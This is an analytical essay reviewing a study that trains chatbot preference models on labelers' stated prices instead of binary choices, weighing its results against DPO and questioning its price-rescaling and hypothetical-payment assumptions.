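The most informative experiment used pairs of simplified chatbots that differed on only three prompts, so labelers could say directly which chatbot they preferred overall. In 401 tests, a method trained on prices selected the preferred chatbot 90.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% for DPO trained on choices. In the 48 tests where the two methods disagreed, the price-based method was right 92% of the time and DPO 33%. Both counted as right when the labeler had no overall preference.

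This is good evidence that prices contain information about which prompts matter. The result may overstate the benefit, because the researchers piloted several designs and expanded this one after it looked promising. They also didn't test prices against strength labels, so we don't know whether "slightly better" and "much better" would have worked as well as prices.

The results for a full-sized chatbot, Mistral-7B, are less clear. On held-out pairs, the version trained on prices identified the preferred answer 51.6% of the time and the DPO version 51.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. Weighting the pairs by price widened the gap, to 56.7% against 52.8%. The unweighted figures were 65.0% and 50.0% with a weaker drift penalty, but both were 34.0%, worse than guessing, with a stronger one. These results are too unstable to show how much the method helps without more testing.

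Whitfill and Slocum also found that the distribution of prices was more peaked than the logistic curve, and they treat this as evidence against the Bradley–Terry model. But the model's curve describes the noise for one pair, not how gaps vary across thousands of pairs.

### Is a dollar worth the same to everyone?

A wealthy annotator might offer $10 for an improvement that a student prices at $1, even if both care about it equally. Whitfill and Slocum avoid part of this problem because they aim to satisfy a single developer instead of combining many people's preferences. They still have to combine prices from five labelers, so they divide each labeler's prices by their standard deviation.

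Rescaling each labeler's prices to the same spread works if the labelers judge similar pairs, care about them equally overall and are equally noisy. Suppose instead that Eva prices medical answers and her prices typically vary by $10, while Finn prices greetings and his vary by $0.10. After the adjustment, a typical improvement to a medical answer counts as much as a typical improvement to a greeting, which the prices were supposed to prevent. Assigning pairs to labelers at random would avoid this, but a noisier labeler's prices would still vary more, so the adjustment would shrink that person's real gaps.

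Whitfill and Slocum justify the adjustment with a theorem that multiplying all rewards by the same constant doesn't change which chatbot is best. But five labelers have five different constants. When each pair has only one labeler, changing one person's constant changes how much all of that person's pairs count.

The adjustment also gives up the dollar as a common unit, because a value of 1 now means one standard deviation of that labeler's prices. The researchers also tried asking some labelers to value improvements relative to a reference improvement set to 1, instead of in money. This removes the effect of differences in wealth, but labelers share a unit only if they value the reference improvement equally.

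### Prices that nobody pays

The labelers never spent any money. Whitfill and Slocum cite earlier research to argue that stated and real payments usually don't differ much. If people overstate every price by the same factor, the relative gaps will still be right, but the noise scale in dollars will be too large by that factor. Uneven exaggeration does more damage. If someone names a high price for a safety improvement because it sounds responsible, training will put too much weight on safety compared with other improvements.

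The labelers were also pricing answers to other people's questions. A labeler without children gets little direct value from knowing the correct dose for a child, so they have to imagine what a parent would pay. Whitfill and Slocum paid bonuses to labelers who agreed with the others, which gave them a reason to guess the typical response instead of reporting their own. Agreement on a small shared set was about 67%, but this doesn't show how closely the prices matched.

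Real payments would give a better test. A chatbot company could give users a small budget, ask what they would pay for the better of two answers, and then draw a price at random. Users who had offered at least that much would pay the drawn price and get the better answer, and the others would keep their money and get the worse one. Users do best to state their true value, because overstating it risks paying more than the answer is worth to them and understating it risks losing the answer at a price they would have accepted. A company couldn't use this test for the dosage question, because it would have to give some parents the wrong dose.
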